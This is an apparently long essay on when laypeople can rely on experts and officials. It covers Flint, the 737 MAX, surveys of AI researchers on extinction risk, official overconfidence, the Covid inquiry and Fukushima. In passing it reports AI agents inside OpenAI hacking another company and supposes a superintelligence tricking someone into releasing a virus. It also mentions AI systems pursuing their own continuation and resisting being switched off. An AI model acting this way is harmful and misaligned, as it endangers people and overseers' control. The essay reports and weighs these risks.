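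Poortinga and Pidgeon found that public trust in the regulation of genetically modified food depended especially on labels, public consultation, a test to detect modified produce, and companies' liability for any damage. A test lets outsiders check a company's claims, and liability makes the company pay if it is wrong.

People's confidence doesn't always follow these conditions. On a seven-point scale, participants in the study by Pauer and colleagues rated the authorities for commercial aviation 4.30 on average and those for motor vehicles 4.42, although flying is much safer than driving over the same distance. Authorities for fire fighting and surgery scored above 5, and those for climate change scored 2.64. Participants may have been judging the authorities' motives or effort as well as their accuracy.

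An expert's good record also justifies trust only on the kind of question where they earned it. A heart surgeon who has saved thousands of patients has no record on vaccines. An engineer's success with one design doesn't prove that the next will be safe, especially if the new design can fail in a new way.

### When the water was not safe

In April 2014 Flint, Michigan, then under a state-appointed emergency manager, switched from buying treated water from Detroit to taking water from the Flint River to save money. The state's environmental regulator did not require the treatment that would have stopped the river water from corroding the pipes, and lead leached into the supply. Residents soon complained about the water's colour and smell, but officials kept telling them it was safe.

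A Flint resident who trusted her tap water in March 2014 was being reasonable, since she had decades of experience with water from Detroit. That experience no longer applied once the city changed its water source the next month. Lead has no taste at low levels and harms children slowly, so the absence of sudden illness was little evidence that the new water was free of it. City and state officials agreed with each other, but their agreement added little evidence because they relied on many of the same test results. In 2015 the state regulator had two high readings removed from the lead figures, which brought the city below the federal limit for action.

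Some better evidence about Flint's water came from outside the agencies responsible for it. In October 2014 General Motors stopped using the water at its Flint engine plant because it was corroding parts. The company had no need to reassure anyone about the water and would lose money if it misjudged the corrosion. In September 2015 researchers from Virginia Tech reported high lead levels in residents' water, and a local paediatrician, Mona Hanna-Attisha, showed that the share of young children with raised blood lead levels had increased since the city stopped using Detroit's water. The city switched back the following month. Prosecutors charged more than a dozen officials, but none went to prison. Years later, many residents still drank bottled water even though tests found lead levels within federal limits.

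Aviation has also failed people who had good reason to trust it. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after a new flight-control system repeatedly forced their noses down. The American regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety assessment, so it was less independent than passengers might have thought, and the long safety record of earlier 737s was little evidence that the new system was safe. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide within days of the second crash, which they could do because the failure was obvious and nearly everyone who could respond to it was still alive.

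## Can people rely on AI experts in the same way?

People can rely on AI experts only in part. These experts can explain how today's systems work and where they go wrong, much as an engineer can explain a crash. But none of them has a track record of judging the chance that AI will kill everyone, and their estimates differ widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks it is effectively zero.

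A layperson can still try Goldman's five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, how far the experts agree, what third parties think of them, what the experts stand to gain, and their track records. She will learn less from this evidence about AI catastrophe than about cracks in a building.

### Listening to the arguments

In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a research group, suggests that a superintelligent AI could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks such an attempt would probably fail, because one wrong temperature or misplaced step can ruin the process. A layperson can follow both arguments and may prefer Xing's, since he knows both subjects. But Xing's argument is based on how hard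 the work is today. Larsen is imagining an AI much smarter than any that exists, so nobody can show how much of that difficulty it would overcome.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show popular with AI researchers. They compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found that the two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what would cause what, and rarely about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. But LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative AI as a spam filter blocks junk mail, whereas Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence permanently to building a perpetual motion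 machine.

A layperson can't settle much by looking up facts alone. She also has to work out what the experts are assuming, because about three-quarters of their conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. Pessimists gave slightly more premises than optimists. Each extra premise is another that could be false, even though it can make an argument seem more thorough.

### Half the researchers say at least 10%

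The research organization AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey, researchers gave a median chance of 10% and a mean of 18.3% that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. They answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

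The median had doubled since the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Medians can jump when people answer in round numbers. If two in a hundred researchers had said 5% instead of 10% in the newest survey, the share at 10% or above would have dropped to 49%, and the median would have fallen below 10%.

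AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023 to take a survey. About 10% responded, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. Researchers who worry about extinction may also have been more likely to take part, or less likely if they were tired of the subject.

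The researchers are not independent of one another, so their many similar answers are weaker evidence than they might seem. They read many of the same papers and hear the same famous colleagues, and few can have worked out a probability of extinction for themselves. Like the doctors who copied a diagnosis from the file, they may add little to the opinions they started from.

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. But a researcher could want a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks, so we can't infer from this how many expect extinction.

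### Why only 3% call it their main worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a much calmer picture of the profession. The team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in June and July 2024 and asked them to write down their biggest worry about AI. Of the 3,718 who answered, 3.4% named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

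The two surveys are compatible, because a person can think extinction fairly likely and still worry more about something else. A researcher might see a 10% chance of extinction at some distant date but see students believe false answers from chatbots every week. If the London respondents had given the same probabilities as the AI Impacts respondents, 51% would have put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Since only 3.4% named existential risk, at least 47% would have given a chance that high but named another worry. Similarly, a quarter of American voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues.

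The 3.4% also leaves out some people who worry about catastrophe. A separate 4.0% named alignment and control. Karanam, who did most of the sorting of answers, adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few people who wrote about misuse said what kind they meant. Someone afraid of an engineered pandemic could easily have ended up under "malicious use" with someone afraid of fraud.

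O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for a probability of extinction at all. They argue that asking this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science. They also note that the organization behind the AI Impacts surveys focuses on existential risk. Karanam values the London answers as a guide to what researchers worry about, not as predictions.

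Some of the AI Impacts results support this objection. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2098. AI Impacts is not sure why the answers differ by 56 years, but people with firm forecasts would probably not be so sensitive to wording.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have underrated her methods because of misunderstandings, perhaps partly because the group described its 2022 survey too briefly. Portfolio reports that her team also warns that even experts may be inaccurate about a risk with no precedent. Headlines usually mention only the median, but the full results vary, with about half the answers below 10% and a quarter at 25% or more.

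The London team is right that the median doesn't measure the danger. But their question can't replace the median, because it would group a researcher who thinks extinction is impossible with one who gives it a 20% chance but worries more about jobs. The AI Impacts figures are better evidence that many researchers don't rule out a catastrophe, while the London figures are better evidence of what worries them.

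### Prizes and jargon

Prizes don't help a layperson choose between the experts. LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun dismisses the idea. The award shows that all three know how to build AI, which may not be the same as knowing whether people will be able to control it.

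Field asked 111 AI experts, mostly academics, how familiar they were with ideas from research on catastrophic AI risk. One was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of a system to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever its main goal is. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, while only 2% were that unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method.

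Experts who knew less about ideas such as "scalable oversight" (ways for humans to supervise systems more capable than themselves) tended to be less concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

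That may be true of some sceptics, but the evidence is weak. The strongest correlation Field reports between familiarity and these beliefs is -0.30, so one accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. Only about 25 people knew scalable oversight well enough to count as familiar. Ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship where Field did the study, and they would strengthen the correlation between knowledge and concern. People may also study these ideas because they are already worried. Field also gave each participant a short text to read, in some cases about the dangers of AI. Their views barely changed, but a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

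A sceptic could also object that the vocabulary comes from people who already believe in the danger. Knowing it would then show only that someone had learned the field's beliefs, which could be wrong. A certificate has the same weakness when examiners share their students' mistakes.

The experts in Field's survey were less divided about whether the danger deserves attention. While 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

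### Suspicion in both directions

People can suspect AI companies of hiding the danger or of advertising it. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused them of hiding it. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were downplaying the power of what they were building, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He also said that executives try to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

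A company that wants customers and few regulations has a reason to sound reassuring. Its staff may also persuade themselves that their work is safe. In the London survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But people who worry a lot may avoid those jobs, and the company researchers could also be right.

The opposite suspicion is that experts play up the danger because a technology powerful enough to end the world attracts investors. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at over 10%. Axios reports that many people took his post for a blunder or for deliberate "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

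But Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control, which a company would have little reason to advertise to investors. Coxon denied that his warning was a stunt, and he was leaving the company. The best evidence against the theory that these warnings are marketing comes from people with no such product to sell. Half of the researchers in the newest AI Impacts survey gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance, and few of them seem to have worked at the leading companies. Karanam also found that university and industry researchers were about equally likely to name existential risk as their main worry.

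Coxon's charge has weaknesses too. An outsider can't check what executives say in private, and some of them express worry in public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Safety researchers also have interests of their own, since public fear may help them raise money or sell books. A layperson can reasonably discount all these claims a little, but she can't tell from anyone's motives whether the danger is real.

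### A record nobody can check

Experts' track records would be the best guide, but no expert has a track record of predicting extinction. Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong.

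As with the two hydrologists who disagreed about floods, waiting won't do much to show which expert is right. One expert might give extinction a 10% chance in the next ten years and another 0.1%. A layperson who starts out thinking they are equally likely to be right should be only about 53% confident in the calmer one after ten safe years. If extinction does happen, nobody will be alive to conclude that the other expert was probably closer.

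### Do experts speak for everyone?

Even accurate experts might judge the danger differently from the people who rely on them. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public. Each participant rated 15 of 71 short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years, on measures that included how risky each scenario would be for them personally. On a scale from -100 to +100, the experts rated the personal risk at 19.3 on average and the public rated it at 34.7.

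The experts saw more personal risk than the public did in criminals misusing AI (77.8 against 68.4) and in AI determining warfare (72.0 against 66.4), but less in AI escaping human control (43.9 against 57.2) and in AI destroying humanity (30.7 against 42.3). They also thought AI was much less likely to destroy humanity than the public did. But each participant saw only some of the scenarios, so only about 25 experts would have rated each one.

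The public and the experts both saw less personal risk in AI destroying humanity than in AI supervising their private lives, which the public rated 67.1 and the experts 64.7. Since nobody would survive the destruction of humanity, they can't have been rating only how bad each outcome would be for them. They may have considered how unlikely extinction seemed, or reacted to the words. Petrova (2026) notes in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that the quick format captured emotional reactions more than reasoned forecasts. The answers also date from early 2023, just after ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention.

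Brauner and colleagues also asked about the risk to society, but left those answers out of the analysis because they correlated so closely with the ratings of personal risk. The correlation doesn't show that people saw the two risks as equally large. It would have been perfect even if everyone had rated society's risk 20 points above their own.

The makeup of the groups may explain some of the difference between experts and the public. Nearly four in five of the experts were men, compared with about half of the public, and women in the Polish survey saw more risk from AI than men did. But the public also gave higher estimates when asked about extinction directly. In June 2023, the median American adult put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15%. The median AI researcher in that year's AI Impacts survey gave 5%, in answer to a question that also covered a severe loss of human power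 and had no time limit.

Experts also expect more benefit from AI than the public does. In the London survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier official survey. Brauner and colleagues found that perceived benefits had about three times as much influence as perceived risks on experts' overall opinion of AI, but only twice as much on the public's. So an expert and a layperson could agree on the chance of catastrophe but disagree about whether the risk is worth taking, and the expert's technical knowledge doesn't entitle them to decide that for everyone.

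### Whom the public trusts

Most Americans have little confidence in the institutions that would have to manage the danger. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. Pew put the same questions to about 1,000 AI experts, and more than half shared each of these doubts, so a layperson can distrust the companies without ignoring the experts.

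Americans' strong support for independent safety standards is only indirect evidence of distrust, since people also want inspectors to check airlines that they trust.

None of these questions was about trust in the scientists who estimate the chance of extinction. People can distrust an AI company but believe an employee who resigns from it, perhaps more readily because he resigned. They can also think the company is exaggerating its own dangers. Low trust in companies could therefore lead some people to think the danger is larger and others to think it is smaller.

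### An hour at Harvard

Hearing from experts may change people's beliefs about AI risk. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a talk at their Harvard event in March 2026. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

The 20-point rise in the median overstates how much people's answers changed. People picked from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the two medians are the midpoints of those ranges, so a few changed answers could move the median that far. The mean, which Kestin and Soares also calculated from midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. About 61% of people did not change their answer. People were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so someone who expected governments to step in could have given a much lower overall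 estimate.

Nate Soares gave the talk, co-wrote both the study and the book under discussion, and runs an institute that campaigns about the danger. The physicist Greg Kestin, his co-author on the study, moderated the conversation and put objections to him. The audience was self-selected, and only about half of its roughly 180 members completed both surveys. The poll was anonymous, but some respondents may still have raised their estimates because they sensed what answer Soares wanted.

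Newcomers changed their estimates most often. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This fits the theory that people rely on trust where they lack knowledge, but newcomers were also the most likely to be hearing the arguments for the first time. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give several audiences the same talk, introducing the speaker as an AI scientist to some and as a novelist to others.

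The newcomers also became more confident, by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale. People can learn what Soares thinks and why in an hour, but that is probably too little time to justify much more confidence about a question that divides people who have studied it for years.

### The resignation post

Coxon's post reached a far larger audience, with over 110 million views on X, according to Axios. One person can account for several views, and some who saw the post may not have taken it seriously. Scripps News reports that politicians, news organizations and the singer Sheryl Crow reacted with alarm. Yet polls that month found little change in Americans' general attitudes to AI. Pollsters would have needed to ask the same people about extinction before and after the post to learn whether it changed their beliefs.

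Other experts quickly supported him. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Hinton defended the 10% figure the same week.

The experts' statements were less independent than they might look to a layperson. Coxon and Hubinger had worked at the same company, Coxon and Christiano had both worked at OpenAI, and Hinton was commenting on a number already in the news. Hinton had given estimates of 10% to 20% before, so he wasn't just repeating Hubinger. But the supporters mostly restated views they already held, so anyone who knew those views before September had little reason to worry more when several people expressed them in the same week.

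### What people can leave to AI experts

When AI experts judge how today's systems behave, they meet some of the conditions that make aviation experts fairly safe to rely on, such as frequent feedback and a record that outsiders can see. Millions of people use the systems and notice failures, which can be hard to hide. The Los Angeles Times reports that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company. Experts can learn from such an incident, and outsiders can ask why nobody prevented it.

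AI experts get no feedback on their judgments about extinction and have no record of accuracy. They can check one another's arguments, but O'Donovan and colleagues warn that outsiders may hear less from researchers as more of the work moves into companies with reasons for secrecy. Two-thirds of the London respondents agreed that the creators of AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects in the world, but if experts misjudged the risk and humanity died out, no one would be left to answer for the mistake or to enforce that responsibility.

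AI researchers resemble pilots in that a catastrophe would kill them too, which gives them a strong motive to judge the risk correctly. But a pilot can refuse to take off, whereas a researcher who stops work may simply be replaced. Coxon said that people at Anthropic understood the stakes and were locked in a race to build the technology first. If so, their continued work is poor evidence that they think it is safe.

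People can therefore reasonably rely on AI experts for what current systems can do, and take their disagreement as a sign that nobody has shown the danger to be negligible. They can't reasonably feel safe, as plane passengers do, by assuming that the experts have the problem under control, because many of those experts say it isn't. They also shouldn't treat a 10% estimate of the risk as a measurement.

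People who accept the AI Impacts median still can't use it as their own chance of dying, because it includes outcomes that people might survive and has no time limit. Hubinger's estimate is easier to apply. If he is right, anyone who would otherwise live another ten years has a more than 10% chance of dying with everyone else, but that is one person's judgement. People could instead ask what they would do if the chance were 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Someone who would support the same safety rules at 1% as at 10% doesn't need to decide which of those two estimates is right before supporting them.

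## How well do officials judge dangers they are responsible for?

When officials answer quickly and alone, they judge uncertain questions about as badly as the public does. They have staff, secret reports and a duty to be right, but in studies they were still overconfident and swayed by how a question was worded. The studies covered world affairs, economic policy and disease. None tested how officials judge AI, and few of their questions were about catastrophes.

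### 90% sure and right 57% of the time

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) is the largest study, and covers 63,130 judgements made by 1,894 national security officials between 2015 and 2023. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and were studying at military colleges in North America and Europe. About three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. Each official assessed 30 to 40 statements, estimating the chance that each was true. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

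Friedman measured the officials' calibration, meaning how well their stated probabilities matched the share of statements that turned out true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They did no better when they expressed probabilities in words, and statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

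Friedman graded each official with the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between a person's probabilities and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). An answer of 75% scores (1 − 0.75)², or about 0.06, if the statement is true, and 0.75², or about 0.56, if it is false. Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% every time. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did have some relevant knowledge, but their overconfidence outweighed its benefit.

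People can look overconfident when the questions are tricky. In 1991 the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues found clear overconfidence on ordinary quiz questions, but almost none when they drew pairs of German cities at random and asked which was larger. Friedman's questions were not a random sample of those officials face, so the 33-point gap may exaggerate how wrong officials are at work.

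That problem matters less for the comparison with the public, because 775 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, took the same survey as one group of American officials. When these people rated statements 80% likely, the statements were true 55% of the time, the same rate as for officials in the whole study. Among statements rated 95% likely, the officials did slightly better, with 62% true against 55%. Friedman has found similar biases among students and financial professionals, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025).

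The officials were answering a survey, and they presumably take more care over real decisions. David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian government intelligence unit and found them underconfident. Nicholas Miller found that American intelligence estimates about the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first but improved over the years. Working slowly with colleagues may therefore correct much of the error in quick answers. Friedman replies that officials often have no time for slow work, and that the most senior ones skip it even when they have time. He cites the Bush administration, which went to war in Iraq assuming that the army could easily stabilize the country afterwards.

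### When both answers seem likely

The officials overestimated the chance that a statement was true more than they underestimated it. They were off by 33 points on statements they rated 90% likely and by 22 points on those they rated 10% likely. The wording of the questions might have caused this, so Friedman wrote opposite versions of 280 questions and randomly gave each official one version. For example, some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more.

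The two claims can't both be true, so the average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, or slightly less if a tie is possible. They added up to 110%. The total was above 100% for 244 of the 280 questions, so a few unusual questions can't explain the excess. In effect, officials added about five points to whichever claim they were shown. The lopsided errors imply a similar figure, since half the difference between 33 and 22 is 5.5. Most of the officials' error was therefore overconfidence in both directions, with a smaller tendency to say yes.

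Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with what an interviewer says.

This tendency may distort which dangers governments prepare for, though that is an inference Friedman did not test. If officials raise the probability of any threat they are asked about, the threats on their list will seem more likely than they are, while threats nobody has listed get no estimate. In 2002, for example, American analysts concentrated on whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium and concluded that it was, but the tubes were for rockets. Friedman thinks the analysts would have done better to ask what the tubes could be for and divide their probability among all the possible uses.

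An older experiment gives some support to the point about missing threats. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. When the diagram omitted several major causes, people should have added the full probability of those causes to "other problems". They added only a small part of it, and experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

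It is harder to say how much a tendency to say yes would inflate officials' estimates of a rare danger. Five extra percentage points would barely change a 50% estimate but would turn 1% into 6%. The officials in Friedman's study mostly judged claims that could easily have been true or false, so they may add less to a tiny probability.

### What two minutes of training changed

Friedman randomly chose some officials to read an explanation, which took about two minutes, before they began. It showed them how overconfident earlier officials had been, and that nearly all of those officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer. The 689 officials who read the explanation averaged a Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who didn't (lower is better).

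The two-minute training improved the officials' judgments modestly, but they would still have done better by answering 50% to every question. The training taught them nothing about the world, and Friedman attributes 91% of their gain to caution. Their answers were on average 23 percentage points away from 50%, instead of 28. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the caution lasted.

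This kind of caution could also do harm if officials applied it to rare disasters. Friedman advises them to treat things they consider unlikely as closer to 40% than to 10%. That suits his questions, because nearly a third of the statements they rated 10% likely were true. But a regulator who thinks a dam has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing this year should not raise her estimate to 40%, since hardly any dams fail in a given year. If she wants to be less certain, she should allow that the true chance might be one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

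### Politicians and civil servants

The wording of a question affects the choices of politicians and civil servants, as it does other people's. In one version of a well-known test, a disease will infect 12,000 people and officials must choose between two treatments. One will certainly save 4,000 people, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) gave this choice to staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development, and 22% took the gamble. When the description said instead that 8,000 people would die under the safe treatment, 65% took the gamble.

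*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar test and several others given to members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and compares the politicians with representative samples of citizens. The results are in the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

| Choice | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble, with outcomes described as lives saved | 41% | 36% |
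| Gamble, with outcomes described as deaths | 80% | 71% |
| More money for a loan programme that had lost money | 84% | 71% |
| The economic plan described as current policy | 67% | 64% |

The wording shifted politicians' choices by 39 points and citizens' by 35, but a sample of 154 politicians is too small to show whether the two groups differed. Politicians and citizens also favored current policy about equally. The researchers swapped which of two plans they called current, so people with no such preference would have chosen the one called current half the time. Sheffer and Loewen (2018), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, found that the wording also shifted the choices of 440 local politicians in the United States.

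The loan programme produced the clearest difference between politicians and citizens. In the test, the government had put $500 million into the programme and got back either $450 million or $300 million. The department running it wanted another $100 million, and projected that this would recover the shortfall as well as the new money. Politicians were more willing than citizens to continue. Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* concludes that politicians are more prone to the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. The test doesn't quite show that, because anyone who believed the projection could ignore the earlier loss and still vote to spend $100 million to get back at least $150 million. The fallacy would also suggest that a bigger loss makes politicians keener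 to continue, and it didn't. They may have been readier than citizens to believe the department's projection, even though it had just missed its last target.

If so, their weakness was misplaced trust in officials' forecasts. *In a League of Their Own* reports that other research has reached mixed conclusions about whether politicians make decisions differently from everyone else.

Banuri and colleagues also tested whether staff could read evidence they might dislike. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 people who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. More users recovered only because there were more of them; the recovery rate was 75% with the cream and 84% without it. Of the staff who saw figures about the cream, 65% read them correctly. When the same numbers described the effect of minimum wages on the poor, only 45% did, which is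 worse than guessing.

The staff's politics contributed slightly to the drop. The strongest supporters of equal incomes were about six percentage points less likely than people with neutral views to be right when the figures showed that minimum wages hurt the poor. The strongest opponents were about seven points less likely to be right when the figures showed the reverse.

Talking to a colleague seemed to help with some of these errors. In a follow-up with 81 of the UK department's economists, pairs who discussed the problem were 12% more accurate than the same people had been alone, although they were also seeing it for the second time. The World Bank reports that discussion removed the sunk-cost effect in the same follow-up. Discussion did not reduce the effect of describing outcomes as deaths or as lives saved.

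### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

Official inquiries show how such errors can build up inside a government. They are a biased sample because governments rarely investigate disasters that their officials prevented. Warning signs also look clearer after a disaster than they did before it. But investigators can read the documents and question the people who wrote them.

Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, writes in its *Module 1 report* (2024) that "the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic." Many people in 2019 had considered the UK one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. But officials had planned for influenza for years, and the government's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, covered nothing else. Ministers all but abandoned the strategy when Covid-19 arrived.

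Officials recognized that a pandemic could happen, but they misjudged which diseases could cause one and how many people would die. In government risk assessments, they estimated that a flu pandemic could kill hundreds of thousands of people, but that a new infectious disease would kill a few hundred at most. Preparing for flu was sensible because it had caused four pandemics since 1918, but planners wrongly assumed that a plan for flu would work for any other disease. For example, they neglected large-scale testing and contact tracing, which matter much more for a disease that a country might still contain.

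Coronaviruses were already known, though this looks like a case of a named threat drawing attention away from the others. SARS had killed almost 800 people in 2002 and 2003, and in 2016 British officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a related disease. Hallett criticizes them for learning too little from past outbreaks and exercises.

Hallett found that advisers had too little freedom to dissent and that outsiders seldom challenged them. Ministers, who often had no training in emergencies, heard a narrow range of opinion and did not question it enough. Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled UK government's poor pandemic response* quotes the inquiry as calling groupthink "a systemic flaw" that affected officials, experts and ministers. Their agreement added little evidence, as with the doctors who copied a colleague's diagnosis. The UK's international standing was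 also reassuring, as an index ranked it second in the world for health security in 2019.

Ministers also had little to gain from preparing. Hallett acknowledges that preparation costs money, that the event may never happen, and that politicians are tempted to deal with immediate problems instead. Voters encourage this. In a 2009 study of American elections, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Politicians don't seem to be more impatient than other people. In Sheffer's study, politicians said they would need an average of $14.3 million for a community centre in two years to give up $10 million now, and citizens said $14.6 million.

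### The blackout that Fukushima's regulator ruled out

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant from the Japanese power grid, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down because the plant had no power to cool them. The owner, TEPCO, said nobody could have foreseen the disaster. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the Japanese parliament's independent commission on the disaster (NAIIC), wrote that it "could and should have been foreseen and prevented", according to International Business Times UK's *Fukushima Tsunami Nuclear Disaster Man-Made, Investigation Finds*.

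Before the accident, the regulator had considered the possibility of a total loss of power. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the commission's finding that the regulator told plant operators they need not plan for one, because "the probability was small" and other measures were in place.

The probability that all of a plant's backups will fail together can easily look smaller than it is. Suppose a plant has two backup generators, and each has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, both will fail one time in 10,000. But if there is a one-in-1,000 chance that whatever cuts the outside power also floods the basement where both generators stand, the risk is at least ten times higher. A third generator in the same basement would barely reduce it.

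TEPCO knew more about the tsunami risk than its defence suggests. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a wave could rise more than 15 metres at the site, which was protected against less than six. The managers asked for more research. Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) quotes the commission as finding that TEPCO's management and the regulators "deliberately postponed" decisions despite several chances to act.

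People who deliberately postpone a decision may not have misjudged the danger. Stronger defences would have cost TEPCO money immediately, and the regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission called the relationship "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator served the company it was supposed to control. A low estimate of the risk suited both TEPCO and the regulator. An outsider can't easily tell whether their officials believed the estimate or just found it useful, and the officials may not have known themselves.

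The commission blamed organizations and rules "that supported faulty rationales for decisions and actions", according to Rappler. It did not think that more competent individuals would have solved the problem. For decades, the industry and the government had assured the public that a severe accident could not happen in Japan. An engineer who proposed preparing for one would have contradicted this assurance, so everyone had a reason to keep quiet.

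The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the centre of the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, and a tsunami of about 13 metres hit it. A different company had built it on higher ground, partly because one of its engineers had insisted on planning for very large waves. The water rose to within a metre of the plant's ground level, but the reactors shut down safely. Both companies had the same regulator, so weak regulation did not make the disaster inevitable. Onagawa is also the best evidence that the commission's conclusions did not depend on hindsight, because its builders had planned for such waves in advance.

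### A vaccine for a pandemic that never came

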